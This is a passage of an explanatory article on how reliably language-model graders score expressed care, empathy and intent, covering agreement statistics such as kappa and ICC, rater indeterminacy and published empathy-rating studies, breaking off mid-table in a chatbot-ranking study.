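# How reliably language models grade expressed care, intent and other subtle meaning in text

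## How a model grader scores a text, and how its agreement with people is measured

A model grader is a language model prompted to score or label a text, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". They took it up because there is far more text to assess than people can read, and because many of the qualities they want to measure, such as whether a reply expresses care or a speaker means to deceive, have no fixed pattern that a search program could find. Human raters can judge such qualities, but they are slower and cost money, while a model grader returns a score in seconds. Finding out whether that score reflects the text's meaning or only its wording requires some statistics.

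In an invented exchange, a woman texts a friend, "They let me go this morning. Eleven years." The friend writes back, "I'm so sorry. After eleven years! Call me tonight if you want to talk, any hour." A researcher who wants to know how much care the reply expresses could send both messages to a model with a prompt and a rubric (the written criteria and scale). The model would return a score, a rationale and a quote.

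| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Read the message and the reply. Rate how far the reply expresses care for the person who wrote the message. Give a score, a reason, and the words in the reply that best support the score. |
| Rubric | 1: ignores or belittles the loss. 3: acknowledges the loss in general terms. 5: responds to this person's situation, offers help and asks what she needs. Use 2 and 4 for replies in between. |
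| Score | 4 |
| Rationale | The reply acknowledges the loss, picks up the eleven years and offers to talk. It does not ask how she is. |
| Quote | "Call me tonight if you want to talk" |

Human raters can use the same rubric, and the researcher then compares the grader's scores with theirs, which serve as the reference ratings. The scorer model is the specific model and version that does the grading.

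Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had graders return a question, a justification and a yes-or-no answer, and left out 1-to-5 ratings as too ambiguous. Other researchers show the grader two replies and ask which expresses more care, so the grader doesn't have to apply a scale consistently. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, point out that on the same five-point scale one model may use all five values while another effectively uses three. But choosing between two replies doesn't show how much care either one expresses, since both may be cold, and the order in which they appear can affect the verdict.

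The older method was to count keywords. A program that looks for "sorry" would credit "Sorry, but you had it coming" and give nothing to "Don't cook, I'm on my way with soup." A model grader can at least consider the whole exchange. Code is still better for things that can be counted. When Shergadwala's graders checked a 200-word limit, they almost always repeated their verdict, but the most common word count they cited in support appeared in only about 19 per cent of runs. Shergadwala recommends code for whatever a program can verify and model graders for tone and other matters of meaning.

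### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how closely ratings of the same text agree, whether they come from one grader or several. Validity is how far a score measures the construct (the quality the researcher wants to measure, here expressed care) rather than something else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) attributes low reliability to random error and low validity to systematic error.

A grader can be reliable without being valid. One that gives 4 to any reply containing "I'm so sorry" will always give 4 to "I'm so sorry, but eleven years there and you never saw this coming?", which is the wrong score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a grader to a thermometer stuck at one reading. According to the paper, a valid grader must keep its score when an edit leaves the quality being graded unchanged, and change its score when an edit alters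 that quality. Rerunning the grader on an unchanged text tests neither requirement.

Real graders show the same split. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) had models choose between two answers over several runs, with the answers shown in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. But it also repeatedly favoured one position, and its position bias was the worst of the 21 models tested. The share of wins for the answer shown first differed from one half by 0.19.

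Shergadwala found that model graders' verdicts were more consistent than their rationales. Four scorer models judged AI-written career statements up to 90 times each, on questions that included "Does the response demonstrate empathy?" Repeated verdicts matched 99.99 per cent of the time on the set of tone questions that included this one, but the most common rationale for the empathy verdict covered only 53 per cent of runs. Some of that variation may be only in phrasing, because the clustering program grouped rationales only when it measured their meanings as nearly identical. Even so, the explanation given in one run may differ from the explanation given in the next.

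Random error lowers the correlation between a score and anything else, so poor reliability limits the validity a study can demonstrate. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most √0.40, or about 0.63, with even a perfectly measured criterion. Repeat runs are therefore worth doing, though they are the least demanding test available. Choi and colleagues also varied the grader's instructions with typos, line breaks and synonyms, which tests for a dependence on phrasing that reruns of one fixed prompt cannot reveal.

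### Raw agreement and kappa

To compare a grader with people, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the proportion of texts to which both give the same label. Its weakness is that two raters will often agree by luck, and with a lopsided mix of labels they will agree by luck most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the proportions that rater actually used. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

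Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 replies caring, and agree on 86 of them.

| | Rater B: caring | Rater B: not caring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: caring | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Rater A: not caring | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both would say "caring" 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time and "not caring" 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. The table shows that each rater labeled ten replies "not caring", but only three replies got that label from both.

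A program that labels every reply "caring" without reading it would agree with rater A on 90 replies out of 100, four more than rater B did, but its kappa would be zero. High agreement can also mislead when a label is rare. If one message in fifty is deceptive, a grader that never reports deception will be right 98 per cent of the time.

Some researchers distrust a low kappa when raw agreement is high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) treats this combination as a paradox that needs fixing. One of its tables has 90 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.44. Another has the same agreement but a kappa of −0.05, because each rater used the rare label five times and never on the same case. Shergadwala, who found a kappa of 0.523 despite 99.8 per cent agreement between repeated runs, called the low figure a statistical artifact and preferred another coefficient,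 Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996.

AC1 assumes little chance agreement when one label dominates. It is 0.83 for the grader on the hundred replies above, but 0.89 for the program that never reads them. AC1 therefore doesn't show a failure to find the uncaring replies, which kappa does. Shergadwala wanted to see whether a grader changes its answer on a rerun, and for that purpose the complaint against kappa is fair, because a grader that almost never changes its answer is stable whatever the mix of labels. A simpler remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. For the hundred replies, those figures are 0.92 and 0.30.

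Published figures show how much the mix of labels affects kappa. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model grader labelled whether AI responses violated a rubric. They agreed 86.7 per cent of the time, almost the same as the two raters above, yet kappa was 0.71. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.54, which means the labels were close to evenly split. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. In *A Phenomenal Person and Doctor*, an analysis of patients' thank-you letters, two human coders agreed on 90 to 100 per cent of labels in every category, but kappa was 0.67 because some categories almost never occurred. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every grader they tested.

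Whether 0.71 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* the human pairs reached 0.76, so the grader came close to the human level on that rubric. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which graded the accuracy of answers, used a human-to-human kappa of 0.801 as its baseline. Such comparisons are more informative than the standard labels, such as "moderate" and "substantial", that many papers attach to kappa. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) advises against using these labels at all.

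### Measures for scores on a scale

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of one point receives a quarter of the full penalty with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights. Vanbelle and colleagues give an example in which two experts classed 33 fetal heart traces as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts never differed by more than one category, and the same ratings gave a plain kappa of 0.55, a linear one of 0.66 and a quadratic one of 0.77. Weighting can also lower kappa when the disagreements are large. In *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, Li, Gao and Yu (2023) recomputed one radiologist's agreement with a reference standard and got a plain kappa of 0.22, a linear one of 0.20 and a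 quadratic one of 0.18.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than from raters or noise. Of its two common versions, the absolute-agreement ICC counts a constant difference in harshness between raters as error, and the consistency ICC ignores it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because a consistency figure well above the absolute one shows a systematic bias between raters. With more than about twenty texts, quadratic weighted kappa estimates the same quantity as the absolute-agreement ICC.

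Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ) drops the scores altogether and compares only the order in which two raters place the texts.

Suppose people score forty replies from 1 to 4, with ten replies at each score, and a lenient model grader scores every reply one point higher.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% |
| Plain kappa | −0.23 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
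| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 |

All seven figures are correct. A researcher can use this grader to find out which of two chatbots writes the more caring replies, provided it is equally lenient to both. It is not suitable for counting how many replies reach a 3, because thirty do by the grader's scores and only twenty by people's. *Judge's Verdict* therefore uses correlation only as a first step, then computes kappa to see whether the scores themselves match.

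### The same grader on a different set of texts

An ICC depends on both the grader and the set of texts. If a grader's noise has a variance of 0.25 and the true scores of the replies vary widely, with a variance of 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. If the replies are all similarly warm, so that their true scores have a variance of only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.50, even though the grader's noise is the same.

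*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated the effect with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how strongly the items on a checklist vary together. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every item. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. In simulations that held the grader's error rate at 4.72 per cent and changed only the spread of the answers, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

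Zhu uses this point to criticize Choi and colleagues, who set 0.7 as the minimum acceptable reliability and take a lower figure to mean that the model itself is unfit to grade. Their own results support the objection. All seven of their models had reliabilities of 0.34–0.53 when grading whether chat replies were understandable, but 0.83–0.93 when grading the relevance of summaries. Such a gap would be odd if the coefficient measured the models, but could be expected if nearly every chat reply was understandable. The rating scale also affects the coefficient. Understandability was a yes-or-no question, and when Choi and colleagues moved another criterion, naturalness, from a three-point scale to a five-point one, its reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95 with the same models.

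Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the texts beside any such coefficient and, where correct labels exist, the grader's error rate in each direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 per cent of the checklist items that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1 per cent of those that were present. These two rates show that the grader is too lenient, which a KR-20 of 0.52 could not show.

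## What a text can and cannot show about care or intent

Zhu could count a grader's mistakes on science answers because there was an answer key. No such key exists for care or deception, partly because "Is this reply caring?" can mean how much care the words express, how much the writer felt, or how much the recipient perceived.

Suppose the friend who wrote "Call me tonight if you want to talk" to the woman who had lost her job did so out of duty, annoyed at the interruption and hoping she wouldn't call. Suppose also that she has often told him she dreads phone calls, and takes his offer as a sign that he never listens.

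| Question | Who could answer it | Score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How much care do the words express? | Any competent reader | 4 |
| How much did the friend care as he wrote? | The friend, if he is honest | 1 |
| How cared for did the woman feel? | The woman | 2 |

A score of 4 is correct for the words themselves. Neither the grader nor a human reader could arrive at the scores of 1 or 2 from the two messages alone.

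Published rubrics often mix these questions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had people and models answer 21 questions from four rating schemes. Raters judged whether a response expresses or alludes to warmth or concern, which they could do from the text. They also had to predict how far reading it would make the other person "feel cared for" and guess how much effort the responder had put into writing it. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024) separates "expressed" from "perceived" empathy, but outside raters supplied both labels and nobody asked the person addressed, so the "perceived" label is also a prediction.

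### How far expression, feeling and reception come apart

*The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides empathy into three phases. In the inner phase, a listener resonates with what someone feels. In the expressive phase, the listener tries to convey that understanding. In the received phase, the other person becomes aware of it. Each phase can occur without leading to the next. A therapist may understand a client but run out of time to say so, and a client may misread a reply that others would find perceptive.

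In *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993), Barrett-Lennard expected measures from different phases of empathy to correlate moderately at best. He pointed to counselling studies in which outside judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy usually correlated only weakly with the client's own ratings, and sometimes not at all. He thought a very close correlation so unlikely that he would have doubted measurements that showed one.

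*Are You Really Empathic?* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in ordinary conversation. In 34 pairings, a speaker described an emotional experience and a listener responded naturally. The empathy that listeners reported feeling during the talk did not reliably predict the empathy that speakers perceived. Listeners' general disposition to empathy did predict it, with large effects on items such as "Showed care and compassion". The pairings came from only 18 people, so the null result for momentary feeling is weak evidence that no link exists. Still, it is a reason for caution about validating scores for how a reply comes across by asking its author how they felt.

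How people receive a message also depends on facts outside the text. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) found that people rated AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*). The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human-written language, but rate it lower once they believe an AI produced it. A grader that sees only the text can't reproduce that drop, so to predict reception it would need to know who the recipient thinks wrote the message. It can probably score expression better without that information.

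### Why intent is always an inference

A shop assistant tells a customer, "Yes, the warranty covers water damage." It doesn't. The assistant may be lying, or may have misread the leaflet, and would use the same words either way. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a lie after some piece of evidence $e$:

$$\frac{P(\text{lie}\mid e)}{P(\text{mistake}\mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{mistake})} \times \frac{P(e\mid \text{lie})}{P(e\mid \text{mistake})}$$

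If liars and honestly mistaken speakers are equally likely to say this sentence, the last fraction is 1, and the sentence doesn't change the odds. Suppose one in ten such false statements is a lie, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 9. The grader then sees an earlier part of the transcript, in which the assistant reads the water-damage exclusion aloud to a colleague. If nine in ten liars would have done that, but only one in ten mistaken speakers, the odds rise ninefold, to even. Even with this evidence, a grader that answers "lie" will be wrong half the time.

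The same words can also mean different things in different contexts. "I'll look after your mother while you're away" is a kind offer from a neighbour but a threat from a loan shark. It is a bitter joke from a sister who has just sworn never to enter that house again. In a murder-mystery game, it may be a character's threat that gives no evidence of what the player wants. A grader that sees only this line has to assume a context, presumably the usual one.

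Readers sometimes misjudge intent in real text. In *iSarcasm* (2019), people reported whether they had meant their own tweets sarcastically, and three outside readers labelled the same tweets. By majority vote, the readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 30 per cent. Of the 111 tweets they labelled sarcastic, 50 were sincere. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) reports that an author's posting history helped to predict intended sarcasm, but not the sarcasm that outside annotators perceived. This makes sense if the annotators were also judging without the history.

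Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, ran a broader test on 729 social media posts, with 27 emotions and "neutral" as the options. For individual emotions, the kappa between outside readers' majority labels and the writer's own ranged from 0 to 0.45, whether the readers were people or models. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, found on average 50 per cent of the emotions that writers had chosen, while human readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race found 29 per cent. But the models were no more precise, since about 38 per cent of each group's labels matched the writer's, averaged over the emotions.

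Li and colleagues asked writers to select the emotions they believed their post *expressed*, but treat these labels as a record of the writers' private states. The gap they measured may therefore reflect a difference between the writer's reading of the post and another reader's, more than a difference between what the writer felt and what the post conveys.

### Grading acts instead

One response to these problems is to stop asking about inner states. Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can observe intentions in a transcript, and that questions about them lead to guesswork. A rater can see whether a supporter asked a question, gave unrequested advice or changed the subject to themselves. Similarly, a grader can check whether a statement contradicts an earlier one without deciding whether the speaker meant to deceive, whereas the audit rubrics that name an intention require that judgment.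 Scores for acts are also easier to dispute, because a critic can point to the relevant line.

Raters do not always agree more about qualities that are visible in a text. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts agreed fairly well on how much effort a responder had put in (a median weighted kappa of 0.66), although no transcript records effort. They agreed less well on how far supporters used paraphrasing to show understanding (0.43), although paraphrasing is visible in the text. The experts may have judged effort by length and detail, in which case their agreement shows only that they measured length and detail reliably.

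An old objection is that the acts may leave out what matters. Barrett-Lennard complained that earlier trainers of counsellors, in pursuit of a narrow objectivity, had concentrated on what the therapist says and almost dropped the inner and received phases of empathy. A listener can mirror someone's words in a tone of concern without understanding anything, and a mother who picks up a distressed child can respond with empathy without restating or asking anything. He concluded that empathy "cannot be formularized on an action level".

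In a widely used rubric from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), annotators rate warmth and concern by whether a response expresses none, alludes to such feelings, or mentions them explicitly. "Don't cook, I'm on my way with soup" can only get the middle rating. "I feel so sad for you" gets the top one, even if the next line is about the writer's holiday. The rubric works as a record of how explicitly people talk about feelings. Using it to measure care requires further evidence that more explicit responses are also more caring in the texts being graded, which may not be true among people who show concern through practical help.

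### Ratings on which competent people differ

More careful raters would disagree less, but some disagreement would remain however careful they were. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) starts from this distinction between error and meaningful variation. Its successor, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), gives two reasons why a single rater may find more than one rating correct. The item may be ambiguous because context is missing, or the criterion may be vague because nobody has defined it fully. "Call me tonight" is ambiguous to a rater who doesn't know how the woman feels about phones. "Care" is a vague criterion if nobody has specified whether unrequested advice counts, and a rater can't settle that by reading more of the transcript.

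Most validation studies make each rater choose one answer, which loses information. Suppose two groups of raters judge the same reply, and in each group 40 per cent answer "caring" and 60 per cent "not caring".

| What raters would accept, if free to say | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "caring" | 40% | 10% |
| Only "not caring" | 60% | 30% |
| Either | 0% | 60% |
| Forced choice of "caring" | 40% | 40% |
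| Would accept "caring" | 40% | 70% |

In group B, the undecided raters split evenly when they had to pick. The forced choices look the same in both groups, although "caring" is a minority view in one group and acceptable to most people in the other. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced choices show what raters would have accepted only if the task instructions specify what to do when several answers seem right.

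Forced choice affects which grader looks best, because a model may agree with people about which answers are reasonable and still pick a different one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a grader that performed as much as 31 per cent worse than the one their own method selected. In the toxicity task in an earlier version of the paper, Mistral Small was the best grader by their standard but came second from last under forced choice.

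Those losses depend on an assumption about how often a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The researchers had no record of this, so they tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour. If people are more decided than models, the losses are smaller. The tasks also concerned properties such as toxicity, relevance and fluency, so they don't show how indeterminate ratings of care are.

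Their advice is still easy to follow. The simplest step is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that won't work, raters can mark every answer they find defensible, and researchers can compare those sets with the grader's. Researchers who already have forced-choice answers can collect both kinds of answer on a small sample and estimate the rest (100 items were nearly enough in their experiments). If they can't do that either, they can compare the spread of human answers with the spread of the grader's, rather than use the majority vote. Whoever uses the scores then decides how to treat the unsettled cases. A crisis line might want a person to read every reply that some competent rater could call cold, while someone comparing two chatbots might count each such reply as half.

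The method covers only fixed sets of options, so it doesn't extend to a score on a continuous scale.

### The ceiling on agreement

Whatever its source, disagreement among raters limits how well any grader can appear to do. Write a human rating as $X = T + E$. Here $T$ is the average score a text would get from an endless supply of such raters, and $E$ is this rater's departure from it. The rating's reliability, like an ICC, is the share of its variance that comes from $T$:

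$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Let $G$ be the grader's score. If $E$ is unrelated to $G$, then $G$ can covary with $X$ only through $T$, and so

$$\mathrm{corr}(G,X) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,T)}{\sigma_G\,\sigma_X} = \mathrm{corr}(G,T)\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \mathrm{corr}(G,T)\,\sqrt{r} \;\le\; \sqrt{r}$$

The highest expected correlation a grader can have with the reference rating is $\sqrt{r}$, which it would reach by reproducing $T$ exactly. When the correlation is positive, quadratic weighted kappa is never higher than it, so the same limit applies to kappa.

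With a single rater of reliability 0.25, the ceiling is 0.50. At that reliability, the noise has three times the variance of the signal. Averaging nine independent raters divides the noise variance by nine, to a third of the signal variance, and raises the reliability to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling for any grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
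| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Suppose two equally reliable raters, whose errors are independent, correlate at 0.25 with each other. A perfect grader would correlate at only 0.50 with either of them, so a grader that reaches 0.45 has achieved nine-tenths of what was possible. If a grader agrees with people better than they agree with each other, the reason may only be that its scores are free of one person's noise. Pooling human readers also reduces that noise. In *iSarcasm*, pairs of readers agreed at a kappa of 0.36 to 0.39, while the kappa between their majority vote and the tweet writers' own labels, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.51.

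The derivation fails if the grader shares a particular rater's quirks, for instance because a developer tuned it on that rater's scores. The grader can then beat the ceiling without being any better. $T$ is also only the average opinion of a certain kind of rater. If every rater overrates long replies, $T$ includes that bias, and a grader that shares it gets credit for it. If half the raters find unrequested advice caring and half find it intrusive, adding raters will produce a very stable average of 3, a score almost none of them would give. Adding outside readers also won't make their average converge on what the friend felt when he wrote.

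### The letter and the purpose of a rubric

A grader has to interpret its instructions, even when people agree on what is being measured and the reference ratings are good. Suppose that, under the rubric, any response that makes a false claim about a certain drug should fail. A user asks about that drug, but the response discusses only a different one. The grader may note that the response missed the question and still pass it, because it makes no claims about the drug in the rubric. That is correct by the letter of the rubric, but the person who wrote it would probably have wanted a fail.

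Some people argue from such cases that, in general, a grader that applies its criteria literally undercounts failures, while one that follows their purpose overcounts them. If this held, a researcher could run both graders and know that the true failure rate lay between their results.

Grading by the letter of a rubric gives a lower bound on the true failure rate only under conditions that rubrics for care often don't meet. The measured failure rate equals the true rate, minus the failures the grader missed, plus the good replies it wrongly failed. It is therefore a lower bound when the wrongly failed replies don't outnumber the missed failures. This is certain if everything the rubric lists as a failure really is one, as with false claims about a drug, and the grader applies the list without error. But a rubric can also be too strict. If it requires a caring reply to name a feeling, it wrongly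 fails a friend who offers to bring soup without naming one.

Following the purpose gives an upper bound only if the grader errs on the side of failing replies, but thinking about purpose can just as easily make the grader lenient. Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They conjecture that the crowdworkers went by "it's the thought that counts" and credited good intentions over the content of the message. A model grader could reason the same way.

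Suppose that 20 of 100 replies are truly uncaring. A literal grader passes 5 of them because they contain "I'm so sorry" and fails 12 kind replies that name no feeling, so it counts 27 failures. A grader that looks to the purpose passes 8 of the uncaring replies by giving them the benefit of the doubt and fails no kind ones, so it counts 12. The supposed lower bound, 27, is then above the true figure, and the supposed upper bound, 12, is below it. With other numbers, both could be too high or both too low.

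The comparison can still help researchers repair a rubric. They can run one grader under both instructions and have people read the replies that get different verdicts, since those are where the rubric's wording is most likely to differ from its aim. People also need to read a random sample of the replies that get the same verdict, because both versions can misjudge a reply in the same way.

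## Agreement with human raters on empathy and emotional support

Most validation studies only compare a grader's scores with people's and don't examine how the grader reads its rubric. Kumar and colleagues made this comparison for empathy, using 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. Three communication experts, a group of online crowdworkers and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the conversations on 21 questions from four rubrics.

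| Rubric | Conversations | Median length | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowd workers discuss an emotional situation | 75 words | 3, on empathy, relevance and fluency | 1–5 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, with one reply each | 72 words | 3, on warmth, exploring feelings and showing understanding | 0–2 |
| Perceived Empathy | A personal story and a stranger's written reply | 226 words | 9, six of them on how the reply would make the person feel | 1–7 |
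| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats with a simulated partner who has a problem at work | 385 words | 6, on what the supporter did | 1–5 |

Each rubric had its own 50 conversations. To ensure some variety in the three older sets, the researchers drew ten conversations from the quarter that crowd workers had scored highest, ten from the lowest quarter and thirty from the middle. The three experts, who all helped write the paper, had only a brief introduction to the rubrics. Coders in communication research normally train together until they agree, so these experts probably agreed less than they would have with that training.

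Kumar and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, with the same 3,150 expert, 2,844 crowd and 3,150 model ratings as in the preprint. The preprint breaks agreement down by question, using quadratic weighted kappa. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 for pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The preprint's discussion puts the crowd's figure at 0.20, but its results for the individual questions give 0.33.)

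| Question | Pairs of experts (median) | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter encourage elaboration? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Did the responder give emotional support? | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Does the response express or allude to warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Would the person feel cared for? | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Did the responses show an understanding of feelings? | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
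| Did the supporter dismiss emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The question about warmth or concern is probably the closest to expressed care, and it is the only question on which the crowd did very well. The EPITOME workers had up to an hour of training, and each conversation was rated by just one of them, yet they agreed with the experts slightly more than Gemini did.

Gemini came fairly close to an expert's level of agreement without quite matching it, even though its kappa of 0.60 is slightly above the experts' 0.58. The experts' figure compares one person with another, while Gemini's compares it with the median of three people, which is an easier target because their individual quirks partly cancel. If two experts typically agree at 0.58, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the median of the other three at about 0.66, and a perfect grader at about 0.87. These estimates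 treat kappa as a correlation and assume the experts' errors are independent and roughly normal.

Gemini's 0.60 may also be slightly too high. The preprint's supplement covers all three models, and the medians calculated from it are 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's agreement on "cared for" is 0.47 there instead of 0.60, apparently with the same prompt. When the researchers had the models reason step by step before scoring, agreement on that question fell for all three, to between 0.29 and 0.35. None of these differences is strong evidence on its own, because a correlation of 0.60 from 50 conversations has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.75.

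### Where the good average misleads

The result for dismissing emotions is harder to attribute to chance. In the supplement, none of the three models exceeded a kappa of 0.14 on that question with either style of prompt. A shortage of dismissive supporters probably doesn't explain these low scores, because it would also have lowered the experts' kappa, which was 0.49 on the same chats.

One of the chats contains the line "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts classed it as dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others read it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way.

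Dismissal is hard to spot, perhaps because it often comes in friendly words. Researchers looking for uncaring replies need to catch dismissal most of all, so a good median across 21 questions does little to show that a model is suited to the task.

On "cared for", Gemini and the experts may well have been agreeing about whether a reply was good in general. The experts' answers to the nine Perceived Empathy questions overlapped so much that, for eight of them, the answers to the other questions predicted more than 90 per cent of the variation. Gemini's agreement with the experts was also the same, 0.60, on "cared for", "validated" and "seen". A study that scores care with such a rubric can't claim to have separated care from reassurance, tact or good writing.

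### Experts, crowd workers and recipients

For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, the people who had told their stories also rated how the reply made them feel. Their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11).

One possible explanation is that ordinary people know better than communication professors what makes people like them feel heard. For example, an expert may mark a reply down for giving advice too early, even though the recipient welcomed it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the match between crowd workers and recipients may also be partly artificial. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps out of politeness, and crowd workers also scored generously, so their ratings would be similar even if they responded to different things.

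The formula for quadratic weighted kappa shows how far the second reading can go. For two raters with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and correlation $\rho$,

$$\kappa = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}$$

If the crowd's scores were uncorrelated with the recipients', $\rho$ and kappa would both be zero however generous the two groups were, so shared generosity alone can't explain the crowd's kappa of 0.33. But harsher scoring could lower the experts' kappa. Suppose both groups' scores correlate with the recipients' at 0.33 and all the scores have the same spread, but the crowd's average matches the recipients' while the experts' is two standard deviations lower. The crowd's kappa is then 0.33, and the experts' is 0.33 / 3, or 0.11. Because the recipients' scores are bunched between 5 and 7, two standard deviations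 might be only about two points. Harshness could therefore explain the whole gap, even if experts and crowd are equally good at telling which replies recipients preferred. A rank correlation, which ignores harshness, would help show whether it does.

Even on the more favorable interpretation, neither group predicted recipients' reports well. A correlation of 0.33 means that outside ratings account for about a ninth of the variation in those reports.

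Experts are the right reference for whether a reply follows good practice in supportive communication, and recipients are the right reference for how cared for they felt. On these six questions, Gemini agreed well with the experts but at only 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowd, and the experts matched the recipients poorly. A researcher who picks a grader for its agreement with experts probably shouldn't use it to estimate how people felt about the replies they got.

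The crowd's low agreement with the experts is also partly due to differences in instructions. Gemini's prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication in line with the experts' approach (validate before solving, ask permission before advising, prefer open questions), followed by three conversations with expert scores. Crowd workers on the older datasets had only the guidance the original researchers gave them. The comparison shows that a well-briefed model can apply a professional standard better than a lightly briefed crowd, but not that the model has a finer sense of empathy than most people.

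### Ranking chatbots by empathy

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about empathy scores. They used 1,000 mental-health conversations, each with one message and ten replies, one from a human and nine from language models. Three people with psychiatric training and four model graders scored every reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities the researchers called cognitive (guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety) and three they called affective (empathy, helpfulness and understanding).

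They then averaged each chatbot's scores over all 1,000 conversations and calculated ICCs on the averages, leaving out replies from the grader's own model family. So each ICC measures how closely a grader and the clinicians agreed on the order of about nine sources of replies and the gaps between their average scores, not how closely they agreed on single replies.

| Quality | Consistency ICC, four graders | Width of the 95% intervals | Average inflation | Clinicians' averages, lowest to highest model |
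|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.22–0.40 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07–4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.14–0.44 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32–4.76 |
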